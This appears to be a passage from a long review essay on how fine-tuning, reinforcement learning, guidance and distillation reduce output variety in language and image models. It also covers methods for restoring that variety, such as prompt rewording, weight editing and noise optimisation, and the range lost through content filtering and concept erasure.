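Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the training data. Think's supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's examples came from more sources, including several GPT models.

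The two routes overlap more than the table suggests, because Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety. This second round of fine-tuning raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, so supervised fine-tuning can evidently restore variety as well as remove it. The broader data is a plausible reason, although Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

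The paper attributes DPO's small effect on Think to how little variety was left to remove. This explains only part of the difference between Think and Instruct, because DPO removed about a tenth of the variety Think had left and more than a third of what Instruct had left. Instruct's preference data also differed, with longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, so its greater loss could have come from the data as well as the starting point.

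A habit learned at the supervised stage may come from an earlier reward, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5's training examples. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, had already been trained with reinforcement learning, but the study doesn't measure how varied the teachers were.

*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) also places the loss at supervised fine-tuning, using a measure that doesn't depend on embeddings. It compares a model's accuracy on its first attempt with the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. During fine-tuning, first-attempt accuracy rose while the chance of success across several attempts fell quickly, and reinforcement learning didn't restore it.

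For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With 16 attempts, it will solve nearly all of them. After tuning, it always solves 60% of the problems and always fails the rest in the same way. Its first-attempt accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%, but the share of problems it solves within 16 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether Think's written reasoning was causing the narrowing. When they forced the model to answer without it, accuracy fell by up to 32%, but the answers generally became no more varied. Stories were a slight exception, regaining 0.046 of the 0.34 they had lost in embedding distance. So most of the narrowing must come from training rather than from the reasoning the model writes before each answer.

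### Why the 93% doesn't clear taste-based rewards

At first sight, the RL-Zero result is strong evidence against blaming rewards, especially since its training had no KL penalty.

However, RL-Zero learned mainly from checkable rewards. These give every correct answer the same score, so they should reduce variety less than a reward model trained on preferences, which rarely gives two answers the same score.

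Even among the RL-Zero models, the loss of variety depended on the reward. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99% of its variety, and the versions trained on programming kept 88%. None of the rewards was for creative writing, and the models' stories were about as varied as the base model's and won about half of their comparisons with the base model's stories. Training may have left the stories largely unchanged, which would explain why they stayed varied.

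The training also seems to have had little effect on mathematics performance. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Retaining 93% of the variety would be more impressive if the models had improved as much as Think did.

Checkable rewards can also greatly reduce variety. On the same mathematics problems, Instruct's reinforcement-learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety, although it removed only 5% on average. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward concentrated the model's answers on its dominant correct method.

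No experiment has yet applied a reward model trained on human taste directly to a base model and measured the variety of its stories as their quality improved. Peeperkorn and colleagues' DPO results come closer to this, and they are a reason to keep suspecting that taste-based tuning reduces variety, even though RL-Zero kept most of it.

### Tuned models that vary too much

A model can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares tuned models with people using the probability that two independent answers match. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers to a survey question, two of them will match 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$). If a model splits 90%, 5% and 5%, two of its answers will match about 82% of the time. Dividing the model's probability by the human one gives a ratio of 2.1. A ratio above 1 means the model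 is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

The researchers tested four small tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closest to the human level.

They then had each model write 32 programs for each problem in a large set and measured how similar the programs' structures were. Both Gemma models were again more uniform than human programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Qwen3.5-4B was therefore too uniform on surveys and too varied on programming.

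In the programming study, the human programs had all passed as correct solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. A small model can get a problem wrong in many ways, so some of its extra variety may be mistakes. The study also doesn't include the models' base versions, so it can't show that tuning made any of them more varied.

Its more useful result for the argument about stages concerns what happens with further supervised fine-tuning. After roughly 3,000 human survey answers, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. The researchers explain this with a bound. Let $p$ be the distribution of people's answers, $q$ the model's, and $C$ the probability that two answers match. Then

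$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the KL divergence on the right as the model learns to predict the examples. If it falls to 0.01, the two probabilities can't differ by more than 0.1. In the survey example, people match 38% of the time, so the model would have to match itself between 28% and 48% of the time.

The bound applies to whatever distribution the examples come from. Training pulls a model towards the variety of its sources, whether those are many people or two similar models. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the same method can have very different effects depending on the data.

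The guarantee depends on the model learning the examples well. With little training data, Qwen3.5-2B moved away from the human level before returning to it, and its ratio on one American survey reached 2.22. A small, good dataset can therefore make a model's answers less varied even when the people who supplied the examples disagreed as much as other people do.

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

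A loss of variety is harmless if only errors disappear. Wu and colleagues found a damaging loss of variety in book reviews, but they also found that models were more likely to write efficient programs, and few users would prefer slow ones.

For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was of this harmless kind. They measured the average distance among all of a model's answers, then among only the correct ones. For example, if tuning reduced the distance from 0.40 to 0.15 among all answers and from 0.30 to 0.14 among correct ones, the losses would be 0.25 and 0.16. About 64% of the narrowing would then remain after removing the mistakes.

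| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The quality-control explanation fits programming best and instruction-following worst, where most of the lost variety was among acceptable answers. Many different poems can pass the check for a request such as "write a poem in exactly four lines", so a model can lose a lot of variety among correct answers.

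Even the programming figures may understate how much variety Think has lost, because embeddings can miss differences between programs that do the same thing. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead, Think's programs were much more alike than the base model's, though the figures they quote for the two models come from different sets of problems.

Losing variety among correct answers reduces the benefit of *majority voting*, in which a program asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. With 16 attempts at the school mathematics problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers rarely differed. Think still scored much higher, with 93% on its first attempt compared with about 80% for the base model after voting. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions,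 voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Stories have no correct answers, so Karouzos and colleagues couldn't divide the loss of variety in the same way for fiction. They measured quality by having GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two stories. The tuned models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

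A user who wants one good story would readily accept less variety in exchange for higher quality. Tuning may even have increased the number of usable stories. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories of many kinds, but only three are worth reading, so the usable stories cover at most three kinds. A tuned model that writes 97 good stories of 2.6 effective kinds gives users almost as much usable variety without making them read through 97 bad stories. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this argument, in which preference-tuned models showed more variety than others among high-quality outputs.

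Much of the base model's variety also seems to have consisted of failures. Its stories scored only 0.23 on a measure of distinct words and phrases, compared with 0.80 for Think. Since the stories differed a lot from one another in meaning, the repeated phrases probably occurred within individual stories, as happens when a base model gets stuck in a loop. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that tuned models' stories were more likely to fall within the range of human ones. Li and colleagues' base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as human authors.

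Looping text is very easy to beat, so a 97% win rate over it doesn't show that the tuned stories are good by human standards, or that a model had to lose so much variety to write them. The judge may also have favoured a familiar style, since Instruct's training examples included answers from GPT-4.1, a larger model in the judge's family.

More importantly, the judge compared one pair of stories at a time, so a tuned model that wrote the same excellent story for every request would have won just as often.

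The same limitation applies to Peeperkorn and colleagues' measure of quality. They used embeddings to check whether each generated story resembled at least some human ones, so a model that always produced one typical human story would get a perfect score. That model would score poorly on their separate measure of coverage, which fell after tuning, but coverage drops as much for a missing bad story as for a missing good one.

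Researchers could test the quality-control argument for fiction by generating many base-model stories, keeping only those that human readers rate as highly as the tuned model's, and counting how many different kinds remain. A count close to 2.6 would mean that tuning had removed mostly bad stories, while one closer to 6.9 would mean that it had also discarded many good ones. Giving the base model an opening to continue, as Peeperkorn and colleagues did, would make the test fairer by preventing many of the model's failures.

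The argument is weakest for questions on which people legitimately disagree. Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on prompts about contested topics. Some of the lost variety must have been incoherent text, but fixing incoherence doesn't require answers to be so similar. Embeddings can't show which viewpoints disappeared, though, and Think's answers still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or mere inconsistency.

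### Readers who have seen it before

Another defence of tuned prose is that it is adequate and people are tired of it only because they have read so much of it. On this view, a reader who had never used a chatbot would not mind a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Any style read by as many people as ChatGPT's would eventually become irritating, however good it was at first.

This is plausible, and it would explain how raters can prefer a style that the public later mocks. A rater comparing two answers may be seeing a particular turn of phrase for the first time. GPT-4.1 mini compares every pair of stories without any record of the previous ones. Neither kind of judgment can measure how people respond to a style after seeing it a hundred times.

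The loss of variety still does harm when people tire of a style through overexposure, because they tire faster when the style varies less. As a rough illustration, if the effective numbers were counts of equally common plots, a reader's second story would repeat the plot of the first 38% of the time with 2.6 plots and 14% of the time with 6.9. The tuned model's reader would get bored sooner even if every story were well written.

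Overexposure also can't explain why tuned models use some grammatical constructions several times as often as human writers do, and a newcomer could find those constructions awkward on first reading. An experiment could separate the effects of overexposure and poor prose by asking people with little experience of chatbots to rate either varied or repetitive collections of tuned prose. If overexposure is the main problem, both groups should rate the first few pieces well, and ratings should fall faster in the repetitive group. If the prose itself is poor, ratings should be low from the start.

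People who never chose to use a model may be the most exposed to the problem. An editor who receives 200 submissions written with the same chatbot will read far more of its prose than any of the authors did, and each author may think their story is good.

### Rival causes in image models

Loss of variety is harder to attribute to a training stage in image generators, because two techniques that don't depend on anyone's preferences also reduce variety. These are guidance and *step distillation*, which trains a fast model to do in a few steps what a slower one does in dozens.

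Step distillation probably narrows the output, for three reasons. The early steps of generation normally settle a picture's layout and subject, and a fast model has to compress them into one or two. Some distillation methods also train the fast model against a discriminator, which can cause mode collapse, as it does in generative adversarial networks. If the slower model uses strong guidance when producing the training examples, the fast model will learn to produce similarly narrow pictures without guidance.

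Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, measured the variety of images from two popular distilled models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, generating four images per prompt from independent random noise. The average Vendi score, out of a possible 4, was 2.00 for SDXL-Turbo and 2.01 for FLUX.1 schnell.

A set of four pictures can score 2 if it consists of two pairs of identical pictures with nothing in common between the pairs, or if all four are different but every two have a similarity of about 0.75. That similarity might not be unusual for four ordinary photographs of a dog, so a score of 2 doesn't have to mean that half the pictures are duplicates. A comparison with real photographs for the same prompts would show how much of the similarity comes from the subject.

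Harrington and colleagues wanted to make these models more varied, not to find out what had narrowed them, so their figures don't show how much of the lost variety is due to each of distillation, guidance and preference tuning. Citing them as evidence about preference tuning alone would be a mistake.

Blaming preference tuning for all the lost variety can greatly overstate its effect. Suppose distillation, guidance and preference tuning each preserve 80% of the variety that reaches them, so together they preserve about 51%. Someone who compared the original model, running slowly and without guidance, with the finished product would see a loss of about 49%, more than double the 20% that preference tuning removes.

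Experiments that change only the reward training give better evidence. In Kang and colleagues' tests, variety fell as the aesthetic score rose, and neither distillation nor a change of guidance weight would explain the fall. This shows that preference tuning can reduce an image model's variety, but not how much of the sameness in a commercial generator comes from preference tuning.

The causes also interact. For example, reinforcement learning made Krea 2's unguided pictures look more like guided ones. Switching guidance off after such tuning might restore little variety, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that guidance had never mattered much. Measuring the same model's variety at several guidance weights, before and after tuning, would show how the effects of guidance and tuning overlap. For a distilled model, the researcher would also need the slower model it was distilled from.

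## Whether variety can be recovered without changing the reward

After training, developers and users can try to recover lost variety by switching off guidance, changing how they sample from the model, rewording the prompt, editing the weights or fine-tuning the model again. Methods that add no new examples can work only if tuning made the alternatives unlikely rather than removing them from the model.

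### Erased or only unlikely

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, only by changing how people use a finished model. Jiang and colleagues had called for solutions at the training stage, but Schaeffer and colleagues, responding to them, found that simple rewordings of a prompt reliably raised measured diversity.

The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Karouzos and colleagues compared OLMo's tuned versions with its base version and tried to restore variety by removing the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to different prompts, without any base versions. A method can reliably raise variety and still recover little of what tuning removed. OLMo's stories went from 6.9 effective kinds to about 2.6 after tuning, so a prompt that raised the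 number to 3.5 would be a clear improvement but recover only about a fifth of the loss.

Karouzos and colleagues also say that the collapse is in the model's weights. That is true but doesn't show whether a different prompt could recover variety, because the weights determine the response to every prompt. A model could tell the same joke to everyone who asks for one and still write fifty different jokes when asked for fifty.

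A language model rarely assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, so an "erased" answer is one too unlikely to appear in practice. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance is one in a billion, repeated attempts are useless, and only a method that raises the answer's probability can recover it.

### Why sampling settings recover so little

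A small rise in temperature can ruin a model's stories while barely changing how often it uses its most common character name. Suppose a tuned model gives one name a 98% chance and two others 1% each. At each of 200 other points in the story, one token has a 99.9% chance, and 10,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lowers the chance of the most likely name only to 96%, but raises the share of stories with at least one senseless token from 18% to 95%.

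Two common rules guard against this by removing unlikely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90%. *Min-p* keeps tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction, such as a tenth, of the top token's. But both rules filter only by probability, so they can remove sensible tokens along with nonsense. At a temperature of 1, either would remove the two rarer names in the example and leave only the favourite.

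Jiang and colleagues found that the Hivemind answers stayed similar even with min-p sampling, and they took this as a reason to look for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule doesn't show whether other methods would work, and that Jiang's team didn't test any change to training.

They also doubt that min-p increases variety. Schaeffer also led an earlier reanalysis of human ratings that min-p's developers had collected in two evaluations. It found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them, and also found that the developers had left out a third of the scores from the first evaluation.

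Sampling settings may also exaggerate the measured loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 95% for every model. If the program applies the temperature first, as is usual, a token with a 10% chance and only one alternative falls to 2.5%, and top-p then removes it. An answer that a tuned model would otherwise give one time in ten could therefore never appear in the test. These settings probably reduced the base model's variety less because its probabilities were more spread out.

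Most people use chatbots through apps that don't offer these settings, so they would benefit only if companies changed the defaults.

### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their plain request for a metaphor on the same 15 models and 12 topics. They chose the wordings before seeing any results. The mildest only added the word "creative". The other four asked for an original metaphor without clichés, inspiration from an unexpected field, the work of a poet known for startling imagery, or something most language models wouldn't write.

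One of their measures was *effective rank*, which estimates how many independent directions the answers' embeddings spread in. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 for the average model and from 43.7 to 120.2 when all the models' answers were pooled. Across the topics and measures, each rewording produced more varied answers than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons. Longer answers can't explain this, since the most effective wording produced the shortest ones.

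The evidence for new ideas is weaker. A language model also sorted the answers by core idea. Among the answers it could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of all answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

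An answer may be hard to classify because its idea is fresh or because it is muddled, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test the answers' quality. Their result is good evidence that prompts can make a tuned model's answers more varied, but not that the extra variety is worth reading.

Prompting doesn't change every habit. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' tests, asking for no clichéd names had little effect. A model can change its imagery and sentence structure, which changes the text's embeddings, and still give its heroine a clichéd name such as Elara.

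An ordinary user won't know that a prompt about startling poets helps, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company could add such instructions itself. They would suit someone who wants a poem but not someone asking how mortgages work, so the company would have to recognise which requests call for variety.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who attributed mode collapse to typicality bias, also proposed Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method for getting around the collapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* illustrates it with a request for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The model writes the list, and a program then picks one joke at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

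Suppose a model tells the same joke 98% of the time when someone asks for one joke. Two answers then match about 96% of the time. If someone instead asks for five jokes with a probability for each, even the model's most likely list should contain four others, because five identical jokes wouldn't satisfy the request. If the model always wrote the same list, with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10%, two jokes drawn using those probabilities would match only about 25% of the time.

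The model generates the stated probabilities as text, just as it generates the jokes, so they may not match how often it would tell each one. An independent test suggests that they add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked simple questions and measured how much of the range of valid answers each prompt covered. The table shows the results for up to 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
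|---|---|---|
| Ask for all the answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Ask for all the answers, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Asking for a long list worked about as well as Verbalized Sampling, or better. But simple questions are an easy case, and a model that can list many correct facts may still struggle to think of five good plots.

The metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected are a more relevant example. In 132 of their 750 answers about time, the models offered several metaphors without being asked to. Of the 37 things time was compared to, 26 appeared only in those lists. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the answers but only 1.9 among those that gave a single metaphor. Tuning clearly hadn't erased these alternatives in the few models that wrote most of the lists.

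None of this shows that the fifth item on a list is as good as the first. A service could generate a list of five answers, hide it, and show each user one item, so users would get the variety without asking. This would mean generating about five times as much text, which hardly matters for a joke but does for a long story. If the service showed everyone the whole list instead, each user would see five jokes, but they might be the same five everyone else sees.

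### Strengthening selected weights

Schapiro and colleagues edited models' weights with a method called CreativityNeuro. They gave each model contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scored how much each weight contributed to processing them. The score for a weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies its size by the strength of the signal $x_j$ that reaches it, and adds this up over all the tokens:

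$$S_{ij} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} |W_{ij}|\,\|x_j\|$$

The method selects the weights that score highest for the creative instructions, leaving out any that also score highly for the plain ones. It then multiplies the selected weights by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This requires no training and no examples of creative writing.

On the test of ten unrelated words, the six edited models averaged the 94th percentile of human scores, compared with the 88th for prompting. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Schapiro and colleagues picked the settings that worked best for each model. *Activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals while it writes, did equally well, but finding the pattern required a set of scored answers.

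Later tests are more convincing because the team kept the same settings for new tasks. The models proposed unusual uses for everyday objects and designed game-show challenges, and 720 people rated the results. Editing raised the originality of the unusual uses by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and that of the challenges by 0.40. It also raised ratings of surprise for the unusual uses by 0.43. Activation steering didn't reliably improve either task. According to Schapiro and colleagues, the edited models repeated themselves less on all three tasks.

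Some of the gain made answers less useful. One edited model suggested hollowing out a book and gluing in strips of wood to make a giant marimba. Raters found this highly original and surprising but less useful than the average answer. Schapiro and colleagues say that unedited answers show the same trade-off, so the method may simply move a model further towards originality and away from usefulness. That could suit brainstorming, where people discard most ideas anyway, better than a request for one practical suggestion.

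The method strengthens existing weights and adds no new examples, so the more original ideas must draw on something the model had already learned. This supports the view that tuning leaves alternatives in place. It doesn't contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who say the problem lies in the weights, because the method changes them.

If a company released an edited model, its users would get the effect without doing anything. But Schapiro and colleagues also found evidence that the weights involved in creative thinking can't be separated from those involved in factual reasoning, so making the edited model the default could affect its accuracy.

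### Learning when to borrow from the base model

A tuned model can also get its variety from the base model it came from. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) starts from BACo, an existing method that divides token choices between the two models. When the next token is uncertain, the base model chooses it. The tuned model chooses tokens that are fairly certain, as well as punctuation and formatting. This keeps sentences coherent but requires running two models.

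Sahu and colleagues used BACo to write three responses to each of 4,000 writing prompts. They put markers around the passages that came from the base model, then trained the tuned model further on the marked text. The resulting model learned to write the markers itself and to loosen its style after an opening marker, so it no longer needed the base model.

The table shows stories from five models before and after this training. A language model scored coherence and relevance out of 5. The writing score, out of 10, comes from a reward model trained on human preferences about prose.

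| Model | Vendi score | Coherence | Relevance | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.91 → 4.75 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.68 → 4.17 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.36 → 3.36 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.26 → 3.93 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.52 → 3.29 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

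In all five models, variety rose by this measure but coherence and relevance fell. Some of the added variety may therefore come from stories straying further from the prompt. The writing score rose for four of the models, so their prose may still have improved.

Retraining did weaken some specific habits. When asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the original Llama model began three versions with the same words, "I woke up to an eerie silence", while the retrained model's three openings all differed. Names also repeated less among stories written for the same prompt, with the share of proper nouns that were unique rising from 18% to 37%.

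Sahu and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare sets of five very short stories from the original and retrained Llama models. This is a better test than comparing single stories because it lets annotators see repetition. They judged the retrained model's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons but more diverse in only 57.4%, which isn't a statistically significant majority. The annotators agreed so little about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those judgements out, which leaves no human evidence that the stories stayed good.

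The markers may matter less than the looser text they surround. When the team fine-tuned Llama on the same responses without markers, the average embedding distance between its stories rose from 0.309 to 0.444, most of the way to the 0.458 reached with markers. The markers still helped with coherence and raised the Vendi score further, from 3.98 to 4.75.

This method provides little evidence about whether tuning erases alternatives, because the base model supplies them again. Its advantage is that users get variety by default. *PRISM* (2026) instead aims to let users control variety, on the grounds that few existing methods can make a model produce it on demand. It trains the model to work with a controllable form of sampling, and this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming.

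### Starting a picture from different noise

Changing the starting noise leaves an image model's weights fixed, so it directly tests whether the model can still produce the alternatives. Harrington and colleagues generated four pictures from random noise, then scored how much they differed and how good each one looked. They calculated how small changes to the noise would affect both scores, adjusted the noise accordingly and generated the pictures again. Repeating this made the four pictures more varied, while another term in the calculation kept the overall strength of the noise normal.

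The table compares this with ordinary random noise and with an earlier method that selects four of 64 candidates. DreamSim, a model of how similar pictures look to people, measures perceptual difference. HPSv2 is a human-preference score.

| Model and method | Vendi score (out of 4) | Perceptual difference | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, random noise | 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, selection | 2.77 | 0.336 | 0.273 |
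| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 4.00 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, random noise | 2.01 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, selection | 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, optimised noise | 2.75 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

SDXL-Turbo's perfect Vendi score is limited evidence of variety, because the optimisation directly rewarded differences on a closely related measure and may have exploited that measure's quirks. Perceptual difference, which the method didn't optimise, is better evidence, and it rose by 74% for SDXL-Turbo and 45% for FLUX.

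The quality measurement has a similar problem, since HPSv2 was both an optimisation target and the metric used to judge the results. Like preference models in general, HPSv2 tends to score conventional pictures higher, so optimising it may exclude some good unusual ones. The method can vary a cat's pose, its colour and the camera angle while every picture keeps the same polished look.

The results show that these models can produce much more varied pictures than they usually do. But Harrington and colleagues found that the optimised noise was no longer ordinary random noise. Most of the change was in its low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark. Random sampling would therefore rarely produce these starting points.

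This suggested saving computation by skipping the optimisation and starting from *pink noise*, which has stronger low frequencies. For FLUX, this alone raised the perceptual difference from 0.307 to 0.362, while HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.297. Stronger versions reduced quality further. Optimising the noise takes longer, but on SDXL-Turbo it produced more variety in about 2 seconds than the selection method did in 11.

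*Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (Kim, Um and Ye, 2025) increases variety by adjusting the noise before generation begins. The method pushes apart the model's rough one-step guesses at the finished pictures, while keeping each guess close to its original version so that it still fits the prompt. The paper reports a better balance of quality and diversity than earlier methods, including on fast models.

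*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the internal features of the model, FLUX.1-dev. During the first fifth of image generation, the method pushes the pictures' features apart in one early block, then runs the features through the same block again to correct them. In a preliminary test, adding random noise to these features made the pictures more varied with only mild flaws, while adding it to the unfinished pictures badly damaged them. A weaker correction gives more variety, but the pictures follow the prompt less closely.

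An image service could build in any of these methods without asking users to do anything. Users who request four pictures would benefit most. If they request only one, they would benefit only if the service chose it at random from a varied set, and choosing the highest-scoring picture could restore the house style.

### Tuning on one author or one reader

Further fine-tuning can replace a model's house style with a particular writer's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports an experiment in which professionally trained writers and language models imitated acclaimed authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the models only had examples in their prompts, but preferred the models' writing once the models had been fine-tuned on the authors' complete works. Lay readers preferred the models' writing overall.

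Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon reached a similar conclusion in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compared AI writing with writing by expert humans. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that tuned models can write only in their usual style, but they also suggest that examples in a prompt aren't always enough, which gives some support to Karouzos and colleagues' emphasis on training.

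A preference for one piece of writing over another doesn't measure variety. A model tuned on a single novelist may write everything in that novelist's voice and reuse a few plots. Variety could still increase across a population if people used different models. Suppose there are 50 equally popular models, and two stories from the same model share a plot 80% of the time, but stories from different models never do. Two randomly chosen stories would then share a plot only 1.6% of the time, compared with 20% if everyone used one model whose stories shared a plot 20% of the time.

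Ordinary users won't get this by default, because someone has to choose the author, obtain the books and tune a model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* also warns that such models could dilute the market for authors' work, even though copyright law doesn't protect style as such. If most people chose the same few famous authors, there would be several house styles instead of one.

Tuning a model to one reader's taste is difficult because few people have a large collection of writing that represents what they like, and their choices between a chatbot's drafts show only which of those drafts they prefer. Preference tuning with a weak KL penalty could also recreate the lighthouse problem for a single reader, so that someone who mildly likes sea stories gets almost nothing else.

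## What refusing risky content costs in range, and what allowing it risks

A better prompt or a fine-tuned model can change how a story sounds, but neither helps much if the company behind the model blocks the subject. Companies can limit content by leaving material out of the training data, erasing a concept from a finished image model, refusing the prompt, steering the model towards a milder answer, or checking the output before the user sees it. All of these methods also exclude some acceptable material, but they differ in what they exclude.

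### Nudity in the training data

Filtering the training data is hard for users to get around. A model trained without nudes will draw them badly whatever the prompt, whereas anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can delete a check on its output.

Filters for nudity can also remove pictures of clothed people. Stability AI took adult images out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, but the filter discarded so many ordinary pictures of people that the company loosened it for version 2.1 a few weeks later. A filter that scores bare skin doesn't measure a picture's purpose, so it may discard beach photographs, medical illustrations and Renaissance paintings along with pornography. Art students draw nude models to learn how bodies fit together, and an image model trained without nudes may fail to learn this.

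Filtering nudes out of an open image model's training data protects less than it first appears to, because someone with a collection of nudes can fine-tune the model on them. The filter also makes the model worse at drawing anatomy, which mostly affects users who don't know how to restore that ability by fine-tuning.

### Erasing a painter and losing a church

*Concept erasure* edits an already trained image model so that a word in the prompt no longer produces what it names. One common approach is to retrain the network to make the same noise estimate for "a painting by Van Gogh" as for "a painting".

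A simplified picture of the network explains why this can damage other concepts. Suppose the network represents each concept as an arrow, as an embedding model does, and erasing Van Gogh removes the part of every arrow that points in Van Gogh's direction. A concept whose cosine similarity to Van Gogh is $s$ then keeps $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of its arrow's length. An unrelated concept with a similarity of 0.1 keeps 99.5%, while a closely related one with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 60%.

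Erasing one concept from a real model can also damage others. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the koala erased could no longer draw a tree kangaroo accurately, and that erasing one artistic style affected related ones. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), erasing Van Gogh changed the pictures for "Picasso" and for "church", the latter perhaps because Van Gogh painted a well-known church. Of the methods tested, gradient ascent and STEREO interfered most with other concepts.

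Erasure can also fail to remove its target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that models edited to erase a whole set of objects at once still produced couches and bear-like toys. Erasing the objects progressively worked better. None of the models then drew a teddy bear, though those edited with two of the methods still produced couch-like objects.

Recent papers report much more precise erasure. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor, with minimal damage to other concepts. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) targets broad categories, including sexual content and violence, as well as painters and cartoon characters. It reports that its method changed the styles it was meant to keep less than the comparison methods did. Some of the earlier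 damage therefore probably came from imprecise methods.

However, these results depend on which neighbouring concepts the researchers check. When *Orthogonal Concept Erasure* removes a single object, it tests the nine other classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and few of those are as similar as a koala and a tree kangaroo. A celebrity is also easier to erase than nudity, because it is clear which pictures show that person, while nudity has no clear boundary with swimwear, breastfeeding or life drawing. A test useful to artists would erase nudity and then ask the model for all three.

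### Living artists and dark jokes

Refusing a prompt leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't damage neighbouring styles. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, declined requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Users could still come close to an illustrator's style by describing its loose ink lines and pale washes. This kind of rule restricts the model's range only slightly and gives the artist limited protection.

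OpenAI's 2025 image generator still refused to imitate individual living artists but allowed studio styles. People soon shared many portraits on social media in the style of Studio Ghibli, whose best-known director, Hayao Miyazaki, was alive. Restricting which artists users can name doesn't determine how closely an image may imitate an artist's work.

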